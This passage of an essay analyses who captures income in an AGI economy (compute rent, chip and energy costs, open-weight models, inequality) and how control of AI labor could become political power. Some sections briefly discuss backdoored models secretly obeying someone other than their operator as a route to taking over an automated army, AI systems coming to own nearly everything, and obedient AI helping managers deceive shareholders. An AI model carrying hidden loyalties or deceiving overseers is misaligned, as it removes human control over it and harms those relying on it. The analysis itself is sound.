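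Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a sales assistant is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. That would resemble the gradual path in Restrepo's model, where workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other work. But in the model those workers' pay falls while they move, whereas the payroll data show little change in base pay and few extra departures. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners instead, so the people harmed so far are mostly those who were never hired.

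## Whether the income goes to the owners of compute

Restrepo concludes that almost all income in an AGI economy eventually goes to compute, but this does not show that its owners would grow rich. He takes the growth of compute as given, so nobody in his model pays to build a data center. Real owners would spend part of their income on chips, buildings and electricity, and on replacing machines that wear out or become obsolete. A data center that takes in $100 million a year and costs $95 million a year to finance, run and replace leaves its owner with only $5 million a year.

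In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that these missing costs could delay his AGI economy for a long time. What a dollar buys in ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer. If their improvement slows too, and algorithms stop improving, every further increase in computing power will cost proportionally more. Investors may then stop adding compute while people still do much of the work.

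### Normal return and rent

The normal return on an investment is the lowest return that makes it worth making, given its risk. Economists use "rent" to mean income above that level, which an owner receives because the asset is scarce or competition is weak. Rent in this sense differs from the rental price, which is what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, splits the yearly rental price of a machine into the costs that it has to cover:

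rental price = rP₀ + δP₁ + (P₀ − P₁)

P₀ is the machine's price today and P₁ is its price in a year. The first term is the interest, at rate r, that the money could have earned elsewhere. The second is physical wear, at rate δ. The third is the fall in the machine's resale value as better ones appear, and for AI chips it may be the largest. Albrecht suggests that a chip could lose about 30 percent of its value a year, mostly to obsolescence. If investors also want a 3 percent return, a $100,000 machine has to bring in $33,000 a year after running costs before its owner earns any rent.

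### One chip's account

Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72. According to estimates that IntuitionLabs (2026) collected, a rack costs about $5.0 million, or $5.7 million installed, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. That is about $79,000 per installed chip and, at the middle of the range, $4,500 a year in running costs. A large cluster needs roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, which costs about $1,400 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity is probably about a third of the running costs.

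Suppose the chip lasts six years and is then worthless, as in CoreWeave's loan agreements (Cape Fear Advisors, *The Second Contract*, 2026). CoreWeave's lenders charge about 9 percent, so take 10 percent as the normal return. Repaying $79,000 over six years with 10 percent interest takes $18,200 a year, and running costs bring the total to $22,700. If customers use the chip 85 percent of the time, or 7,446 hours a year, the owner breaks even at $3.05 an hour.

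| Hourly rental price | Yearly income | Yearly cost, including a normal return | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.05 (break-even) | $22,700 | $22,700 | $0 |
| $5.45 (median posted price for the newest chips) | $40,600 | $22,700 | $17,900 |
| $10.85 (market price of a B300) | $80,800 | $22,700 | $58,100 |

The middle price is the November 2026 figure from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. It is probably too low for this chip, because it covers a group of GPUs that includes a gaming card. The highest is the late-November price of the B300, the chip in these racks, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the chip would pay for itself in about a year.

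Investors can't count on the rental price staying at $10.85 for six years. If it fell 30 percent a year, the owner would need to start at about $5.70 to earn a normal return, and if it halved every year, at about $8. In both cases the chip would still earn more than a normal return, but only if its owner could charge the full market price from the start.

Most owners can't charge more when the market price rises, because they have already signed contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that AI developers rent huge clusters for four or five years at a time, on terms that typically give the cloud company a percentage return in the teens. The chip in the table would earn a 15 percent return at only about $3.40 an hour. If the market price then rises to $10.85, the developer that locked in the low price gets the difference. SemiAnalysis has also heard of renters subletting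 part of their clusters.

The owners of compute can end up with little of the income from it, as CoreWeave's accounts show. In one quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took in $2,575 million and lost $49 million before paying $640 million in interest, according to *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of 39.3 cents on every dollar of sales, and Google's made 35.5 cents. Those two also sell storage, software and ordinary computing, so not all of the gap comes from AI chips. But CoreWeave relies on borrowed money and rented buildings, so its shareholders get only what remains after it pays its lenders and landlords.

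### How long a shortage can last

Owners of chips keep earning economic rent only if demand continues to exceed capacity, competing owners do not build enough to drive the price down, and the supplier of another scarce input does not capture the gain.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows why a fixed stock of chips is not enough. In one version of the model, compute is one input among several, and people want a fixed amount of what it helps to produce. The payment to compute is then

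η/(1 − η) × spending on the other inputs

where η measures the importance of compute in production. If η is one third and the other inputs cost 30, compute earns 15. Suppose technology improves 4.6-fold. The same chips can then turn out the same quantity with a tenth of the other inputs, which cost 3, so compute earns 1.5. In Song's simulation the payment falls from 64.28 to almost zero, although nobody has built a single extra chip.

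In another version, compute limits how much the economy can produce, and people want more than that. Customers bid against one another, which keeps the price above the cost of production, and the owners of compute collect the difference. Their income rises from 445.50 to 606.53 as the technology improves. These figures come from simulations of an invented economy and use no real data, so only their direction is useful.

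The versions differ mainly in whether people's wants are ever satisfied. Restrepo in effect assumes they never are, by having another chip add just as much output in a very large economy as in a small one. For now, the market looks more like Song's hard limit. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers trying to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's B200 chips on Amazon's cloud, and every new cluster due before August or September already had a customer.

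According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Cloud companies then had spare chips and were undercutting one another to rent them out, and most observers expected the newer Blackwell chips to push the price down further. By March 2026, the H100 price had risen to between $2.00 and $2.70. AI agents and media generators had used up the spare capacity, and expensive memory had delayed new clusters.

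An owner's rent can therefore vanish or return within months. High prices also give every cloud company a reason to build. Total capacity has been doubling every nine months, so there is little sign that the five hyperscalers are holding back to keep prices up, though in principle they could. The main obstacle to competition is the time it takes to build. When Amazon asked a Mississippi utility for power in 2023, it wanted the power within about 20 months, but the wait for electrical transformers was 48 months. AI workers and robots might eventually speed up construction enough that even a severe shortage of compute would be brief.

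### Who else could take the income

**Chip makers.** Someone who expected to rent out a chip at $10.85 an hour for six years could pay about $330,000 for it, installed, and still earn a normal return. An installed chip actually costs about $79,000. Buyers may expect rental prices to fall quickly, or may have promised the chips to customers for much less, but Nvidia could probably charge some of them more than it does. Other suppliers have already raised their prices. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for one common kind of memory were on track to rise fivefold in a year, and that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped projects because the returns were no longer good enough.

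**Owners of energy and land.** Electricity is a small part of a chip's cost, so its price could rise many times over before anyone switched the chip off. The chip in the table uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours a year and earns up to $58,100 in rent. If power were the only thing in short supply, its seller could add about $3.20 per kilowatt-hour, 40 times the assumed price, before taking all of that rent. Restrepo's model can't show this because he sometimes treats compute and energy as a single bundle. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about rare earth minerals, which could limit growth regardless of how much work AI can do.

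Landowners might gain even if data centers needed very little land. In Song's model, people spend the money they have left after buying automated goods on other things, including those in fixed supply, such as good locations. Suppose the price of AI work halves. If people buy three times as much, they spend more on AI and have less left to bid for land. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend less on AI, and land becomes more expensive. The effect of automation on landowners therefore depends on total spending on AI, which has to be measured because it can rise while the price falls.

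In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of land and other natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet, but think that could take a long time.

**Owners of models.** A developer whose model is much better than any other can charge far more than the compute costs. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can be worth about ten times what they cost to use. If that is typical, most of the gain now goes to customers, and a developer or a chip owner could take much more of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. But a developer can charge a high price only while its model stays ahead. A rival developer needs only an equally good model to undercut it,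 whereas a rival cloud company needs power, buildings and chips.

Korinek counts AI compute and robots together as "machines" that replace labor, and notes that a fuller model would separate them. The distinction affects who receives the income. If robots took over physical work in Bara's version of Restrepo's economy, the fixed share of income that physical work earns would go to the owners of robots, who need not own any data centers. If that share were half, someone who owned every chip in the world but no robots would receive none of that half of the income.

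*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the bottleneck is human verification. Companies could produce vast amounts of AI work that only looks useful, and people would earn their living by deciding what is wanted, checking the results and accepting liability for them. This argument is much weaker if alignment is easy, because the work would need less checking. But easy alignment would not help an operator who had asked for the wrong thing, and customers might still want a person to be legally responsible.

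In the short run, most of the gain goes to whichever of these claimants controls the input that takes longest to expand, and that input may change from year to year.

### Algorithms that need less compute

Better software lets the same chips do more. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, a gain of about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that needs 36 chips today would need six in a year and one in two years.

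This would hurt chip owners if demand for AI work were fixed, but it also makes each chip more productive. If a job that took six chip-hours now takes one, and customers want ten times as many jobs, they need more chips than before. The recent shortage suggests that demand has been growing at least that strongly. If the sixfold gain applied to running models as well as training them, then combined with the 2.6-fold yearly growth in raw computing power, it would mean the world's chips could do about 16 times as much AI work as a year earlier. The rental price of an old H100 still rose. Some of the new demand came from models that could do things no earlier model could, so it may not continue if progress slows.

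Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute.

When a new algorithm spreads quickly, everyone's chips become more productive by the same factor, so a company with a quarter of the world's compute can still run about a quarter of the world's AI workers. But a developer that keeps a sixfold improvement secret can match a rival with six times as many chips. When algorithms improve quickly, a company's share of the world's compute is a better guide to its strength over time than the number of chips it owns, as long as no one has a large secret advantage.

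### Whether open-weight models help chip owners

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, weaken the companies that sell access to private models and seem to help the owners of chips. SemiAnalysis lists open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 among the causes of the rush to rent chips in early 2026.

Suppose customers will pay up to $20 for a piece of work that takes one chip-hour, and that a chip-hour costs its owner $3. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge close to $20 and pay the chip owner a little over $3. If the model is free, anyone with a chip can sell the work. When chips are scarce, customers bid the price of a chip-hour up toward $20, and its owner collects the money that would have gone to the developer. When chips are plentiful, competing owners bring the price down to about $3, and customers keep the difference.

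Open-weight models thus strengthen chip owners as a group during a shortage. They can still hurt a company that owns chips and sells a private model, because it loses some of its advantage over small cloud companies. Open-weight models also make chip ownership matter more for power. A developer with a private model can refuse customers or forbid certain uses, but once a good model is public, anyone with enough chips can run it without permission.

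### How fortunes could grow apart

Owners of compute could become very rich without earning any rent, meaning a return above the normal one. In Restrepo's long-run economy, each additional chip adds as much output as the one before, so building more chips does not lower the return on them. If $100 worth of machines brings in $45 a year after running costs and loses $25 in value, the owner earns 20 percent. If every other investment also pays 20 percent, none of that return is rent, but an owner who reinvests all of it still doubles their fortune in less than four years.

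The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. If machines no longer need workers, this check on inequality would disappear, and the share of income that goes to capital, historically 20 to 40 percent in rich countries, would approach 100 percent.

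Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares more than 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Many others have most of theirs in a house, which Trammell and Patel consider about the worst asset to hold in an automated economy, because nobody can use it to make chips, robots or power. Even if everyone in such an economy saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel expect the Gini index for income to settle at a level such as 0.95, compared with the highest recorded in any country so far, 0.63.

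Differences in saving would widen the gap further. If two people start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 percent of the income while the other reinvests half, the saver is 1.8 times as rich as the spender after 30 years at a 5 percent return, and eight times as rich at 20 percent. Higher returns increase the effect of any difference in saving, and the spender no longer has wages to help close the gap.

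The rich may also earn higher returns. Young companies often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, because much of an AI company's value lies in secret technology that small investors can't assess. They admit that AI might make it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings, but they don't expect the gap in returns to close.

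Inheritance would then decide who is rich. Today some people without family money make fortunes by founding companies, which weakens old hierarchies a little. If AI founds the companies instead, people lose this way of getting rich, and a family that spends its fortune can never earn it back. Wealthy parents may respond by putting money in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it quickly. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with cheap labor.

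### Two replies

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but he doubts it would reach 100. For that to happen while labor keeps some value, capital would have to grow without limit. The return on each additional machine would always have to be high enough to cover depreciation and compensate investors for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. At some point another machine may not be worth building, and accumulation would stop.

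Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests. Suppose a machine costs $100, always brings in $35 a year, and costs 30 percent less to replace each year. In the first year its owner earns $35 and loses $30 in value, a return of 5 percent. A year later the same machine costs $70. Someone who buys it then earns $35 and loses $21 over the next year, a return of 20 percent. Obsolescence hurts existing owners, but cheaper machines keep attracting new buyers as long as the machines' work keeps its value. A lasting shortage of land or energy, which he also mentions, would be a more serious obstacle, because AI can't always make land or energy cheaper.

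Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, and calls the inference basic math. He objects to their unstated assumptions that governments will respect property on any scale, even claims to whole galaxies, and that people will go on owning the capital. If AI systems could own property, he expects that they would soon own nearly everything, because they would invest better than people. Easy alignment would partly answer his objections, since an obedient system would invest for its operator. But it would still be unclear whether a government, or whoever commands its army, would let a few families keep most of the world's wealth.

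Mowshowitz is also not much troubled by inequality itself. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, and he would happily live well while someone else owned a galaxy. But he worries that great wealth soon turns into power. That concern depends less on who has the highest income than on whose property gives them control over other people.

### Compute or capital

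Over decades, the income is better described as going to owners of capital than to owners of compute. Rent moves from chips to memory, power or robots as each becomes scarce. A rich investor can follow it by selling one asset and buying another, while someone who owned only chips could miss most of the gains. The account of diverging fortunes also holds if compute earns no special return, because it depends on saving and on returns across all of a person's assets.

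"Compute" describes command over AI labor better than "capital" does. A pension fund with shares in Google has plenty of capital, but its shares don't let it direct any AI workers. Money can't always buy that ability immediately, either. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 older Nvidia chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. A company that already has the right to use a large cluster can put AI workers on a problem the same day, while a richer rival waits for electrical transformers to power a new data center. That advantage lasts about as long as it takes to build more data centers, so it would matter most in a sudden political crisis and least over a generation.

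## How control of AI labor becomes political power

A company can own many AI workers and still have no say over the police, the courts or the tax code. The sociologist Michael Mann divided power into ideological, economic, military and political power. People can exchange one kind for another, as a businesswoman does when she pays for a candidate's campaign, but this is often difficult. A senior FBI official, for example, has plenty of political power but may never be rich or famous.

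Until now, all four kinds have required many people to cooperate. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials, commanders need soldiers, and movements need followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments attentive to what people want. It adds that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has lived without it.

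### Strikes

A strike works because it stops production. In the invented economy from earlier, AI can do both paperwork and care. If everyone there stopped work at once, output would change as follows.

| Compute | Normal output | Output during a general strike | Loss (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 91 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 9,182 | 9,091 | 1 |

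The share of output lost in a strike equals labor's share of income, so as that share falls, strikes weaken in proportion. This happens even if workers are well paid. Workers in the last row earn nearly twice what they did before AI, but by striking they can stop only 1 percent of output.

Workers would keep far more leverage if even one essential job still needed people. If AI could do paperwork but not care work, a strike would stop all production, even with 100,000 units of compute. The electricians who connect new data centers would be in a strong position until robots could replace them. A sudden strike might also succeed during a chip shortage, because employers couldn't rent replacements quickly.

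Kulveit and colleagues expect other kinds of economic pressure to weaken too. Some people refuse to work for companies they consider harmful, but those companies would use AI instead. Boycotts also matter less when the boycotters have a small share of the money.

### Soldiers and officials

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI systems aligned with their commands did that work.

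Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people because machines do the rest, the chance is about 90 percent. Coups succeed more often than the first figure suggests because real officers don't decide independently. Most want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. But plotters still have to convince a lot of people, which they wouldn't have to do if obedient machines did the work.

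Civil servants also restrain rulers in less dramatic ways. An official who thinks an order is illegal can ask for it in writing, delay it or call a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues explain that governments would still want to replace them because AI officials would work faster, take no bribes and build no power base of their own. The same systems could watch the population closely enough to stop a protest before it grew.

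Easy alignment strengthens this route more than any other, because AI soldiers that sometimes ignored orders would be of little use to a plotter. But the route depends only loosely on who owns compute. A plotter needs control of the systems that the army and the ministries rely on, and those might run on a small fraction of a country's chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, political subversion and cyberattacks as ways to get that control. It also raises the possibility that someone outside the state could build an automated army from scratch. Owning a lot of compute and many robot factories would matter much more in that case.

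### Lobbying and persuasion

Rich companies already pay for campaigns and lobbyists. A company could also assign 10,000 AI workers to read every bill, draft amendments and answer every public consultation. British government researchers have found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers. Some owners of compute have ideological power without using AI labor, because their recommendation systems determine what billions of people see.

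Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loop in which companies use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and the new policies make them richer. Such a loop could start without a coup and well before AI replaces most workers.

Persuasion is also the route to political power that rivals can most easily counter. A trade union or a small charity can rent AI lobbyists too, and legislators can use AI to summarize what everyone sends them. An advantage in compute would matter most to someone who also controlled a means of communication, such as a social network, and could decide which side people heard.

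### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can help or threaten an organization's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company offers its engineers free meals because a competitor might hire them away. They argue that if AI does the work, such spending will bring no return and powerful actors "will lose their incentives to invest in people", a problem they call the intelligence curse.

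The argument applies even to jobs that AI might never take. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

Laine had made the argument before in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, where "capital" includes data centers and factories as well as money. Many readers thought his main worry was inequality between people, but he later added a note saying he was more concerned with humanity's collective position and with whether society could still change.

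The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state. Its government can fund itself without taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to make them productive or to listen to them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that a similar dependence on taxes from AI companies would be a sign that the curse had begun to affect rich countries. A government could tax purchases instead, but if most people lived on public payments, it would largely be collecting back money it had paid out.

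Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. A ruler who relied on AI would not have to plan for it running out and would not need people to do this work.

### What oil has done to democracy

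Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison with rentier states and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with evidence that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

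Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman is an encouraging precedent only for living standards, because its people got clinics and schools but could not vote their ruler out. Drago and Laine add that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear from a revolt, and that a ruler who has bought peace with welfare can always return to repression.

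The theory that oil money harms democracy goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Later scholars summarized it as "no representation without taxation". Most published research supports the theory, but Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Many early studies used poor measures of oil wealth, and few later ones deal convincingly with the possibility that politics also affects oil production. Some credible studies have found no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit to democracy.

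The United States and Canada both industrialized with the help of resource money and stayed democratic. Oil revenue arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major oil producers. Smith and Waldner find that oil's harm to democracy is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they argue, the small states on the eastern shore distort the result through survivorship bias, because researchers can count only the states that lasted. Once they correct for this bias, the evidence that oil harms democracy disappears. In other regions since the 1980s, oil may even have helped new democracies last.

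Norway is the best-known example of a country avoiding the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, established democracies may cope with it better than the phrase "intelligence curse" suggests.

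But every oil state has still needed its people. Norway gets about 70 percent of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army and ministries. Researchers can use oil states to test whether a government that needs little tax from its citizens stops listening to them, but not what happens when it needs no soldiers or officials either, which is the more worrying half of the argument.

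The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, about $14,000 in today's money. Turkey may now be an exception. AGI could make most countries richer than this threshold, which is a reason for hope. However, all those rich democracies also depended on their workers, so the record does not show whether wealth or the need for workers protected them.

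### The state's power over owners

A fleet of chips is property only as long as some government enforces the owner's claim to it. Data centers are also easy to tax or seize, because they are huge, stay in one place and need a constant supply of electricity. A government that seized one would still need a model to run on it, but an open-weight model would be good enough for many purposes.

American politicians have already considered partial public ownership of AI companies. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to it. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump said. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) also reported that officials were interested in a stake. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),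 Adam Thierer objected that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for political control, always with the same arguments.

A government can also put heavy pressure on a developer without taking control of its chips. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

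Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, although it expected the company to suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its models. According to MeriTalk, she also pointed out that the designation contradicted Hegseth's proposal, days earlier, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. A week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms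 Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). The Pentagon may not have been defying the ruling, because it had made a separate designation under another statute, which Anthropic was fighting in a different court.

The government was clearly the stronger party, though it needed Anthropic too. Hegseth allowed six months for moving to another provider, so the government couldn't leave at once, despite its anger. A developer with no close rivals would have had much more leverage.

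A strong state can keep data center owners from ruling unchecked, but this does little for ordinary people. If the government wins every contest with these owners, whoever runs the government decides how AI labor is used, and AI soldiers and officials could let that person rule without needing other people's cooperation. So a head of government with obedient AI seems a more direct threat to democracy than a rich company acting alone, and a government and a company working together would be worse than either.

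### Would voters keep their power?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to Kulveit and colleagues that people will still be able to vote. Voters could tax AI companies, keep AI out of critical sectors or require licenses for it. This is a good answer as long as leaders who lose elections leave office. They leave partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying them if they stayed. If AI replaces those soldiers, the value of a vote may depend on whether the AI would stop obeying too.

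In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) doubt that democracy must end when workers are no longer needed. The fatalistic argument is that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy made it easier for workers to organize strikes if they had no political representation, so it may not outlast the need for workers. They respond that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose work employers value little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and that no law of nature requires these payments to stop.

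The elderly are an imperfect precedent for a population whose work is no longer needed. They live among voters whose work is still needed, and most of those voters have aging parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many retirees also paid into the system for decades. Support for people severely disabled since birth is better evidence, because those people never had any economic leverage. But they are a small group, and the rest of the population can demand support for them. No country has yet had an electorate whose work nobody needed.

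As Mowshowitz argued, generosity would be cheap. In the hypothetical economy with 100,000 units of compute, giving everyone their pre-AI income would take about half a percent of output. An owner who resented that tax would have little to gain from fighting it. It would be harder for the recipients to keep the power to demand more, or to object to something other than the size of the payment.

Trammell and Ho also explain how taxes could last among rich people who no longer need workers. If one of them cheats on taxes, the others, whose taxes fund the courts and police, force that person to pay. Each pays because the others would enforce it. But Trammell and Ho admit that a shock could upset this arrangement, or that the rich could renegotiate it among themselves. Renegotiating would be easier for the heads of five companies than for five million taxpayers.

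Owners also compete with one another. A company that tried to dominate politics would face rivals with their own money, lawyers and AI workers. Competition may leave owners with little profit to spend on politics.

Competition protects people from a single dominant company, but competing companies may all want lower taxes on compute. Even if none of them made much profit, they could all do without human workers. Rivalry among the powerful helps everyone else mainly when one side needs their support. In a country with fair elections, rivals need ordinary people's votes. Without elections, people with no useful work would have much less to offer either side.

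### Whom an obedient AI obeys

Even if alignment is easy, people still have to decide who the operator should be and what happens when several people give conflicting orders. The Pentagon and Anthropic had such a conflict over the terms on which a customer could use a model, and neither side's case depended on owning the chips the model ran on.

The owner of a data center can shut a tenant out but may be unable to direct the tenant's model. The tenant holds the passwords, and some chips can encrypt their memory so that the owner can't read it. Even with the passwords, the owner would have a model that its developer trained to follow certain instructions and refuse others.

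A renter that runs somebody else's model controls the model's daily work, but the developer decides in training what it will refuse to do and can give it priorities that outrank any customer's. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with enough compute can retrain them.

A developer, or someone working for it, could also train a model to secretly obey someone other than its official operator. An army that bought such a model would not be in command of it, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists planted instructions among the ways to take over an automated army. If alignment is easy, the hidden loyalty would be as reliable as the open one.

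An AI soldier could instead be built to put the law first and refuse illegal orders. This would replace some of the protection that human soldiers' consciences provide today, and the AI might refuse more reliably. But somebody has to decide what is legal, often within minutes, and courts can take months. Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. An AI told to break up a demonstration would have to rely on its own reading of the law or accept its commander's. Limiting AI to "all lawful purposes" also does little to constrain a government that can change the law.

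Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every action by an AI to an identifiable human who can be held responsible afterward. AI systems would need registered credentials to make contracts or handle money, and the businesses they dealt with would have to check those credentials, as banks check their customers' identities. This could help a court find and punish the person behind an illegal order, if the court still had the power to punish them.

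### What legal ownership is worth

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people could lose control of an automated economy even if they own it, contrary to what many expect. It compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which industry needed in huge amounts. They still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without a revolution.

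The essay traces this to several weaknesses of ownership. Most growth came from new kinds of assets, such as factories and railways, and newcomers who started small built many of them. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying a share of everything, just as an investor today can't buy a share of every startup. They also couldn't capture all the value that others created on their land. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent accordingly, but an industrialist knew far more than any landlord about what a factory would earn, and kept what it earned above the rent.

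Small losses of this kind add up. If established owners capture 99 percent of the new wealth in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. According to the essay, established owners probably capture less than half. If they captured exactly half, their share would fall to about 3 percent after five rounds. In a fast-growing AI economy, the rounds would be short, and the newcomers might be AI systems saving and investing for themselves.

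Easy alignment removes that last danger, because obedient systems would invest for their operators. The essay recommends keeping AI agents strictly aligned with human instructions. Arbel and colleagues propose a suitable legal form, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold the money and compute that its AI managers need. Much of their proposal deals with AI managers whose goals differ from the owner's, but if alignment were easy, the owner could tell the managers what to do, or take the assets out and close the company.

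Other people could still displace today's owners of compute. Chips lose their value much faster than land did, so a company with a quarter of the world's compute has to keep buying chips to hold its position. Today's owners are therefore unlikely to dominate for a century merely by owning data centers. They would have to use their position while they had it, for example by getting laws passed that kept newcomers out.

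Competition could also weaken the remaining owners' control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to companies that let AI decide, and they argue that aligning each AI system is not enough to keep humans in control. If alignment is easy, owners could still stop any of their AI systems, but they might lose the business by doing so, and they may not understand the company's decisions well enough to know when to step in.

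Managers could also still act against shareholders' interests, and AI may make this easier. An obedient AI follows the orders of whoever is in charge of it, which in a large company is the management. A manager who wants to deceive shareholders today needs the cooperation of accountants and lawyers, any of whom might reveal the deception, but AI staff that obeyed the manager would keep it secret. Shareholders could have their own AI systems examine the accounts, but those systems would have only the information the company released.

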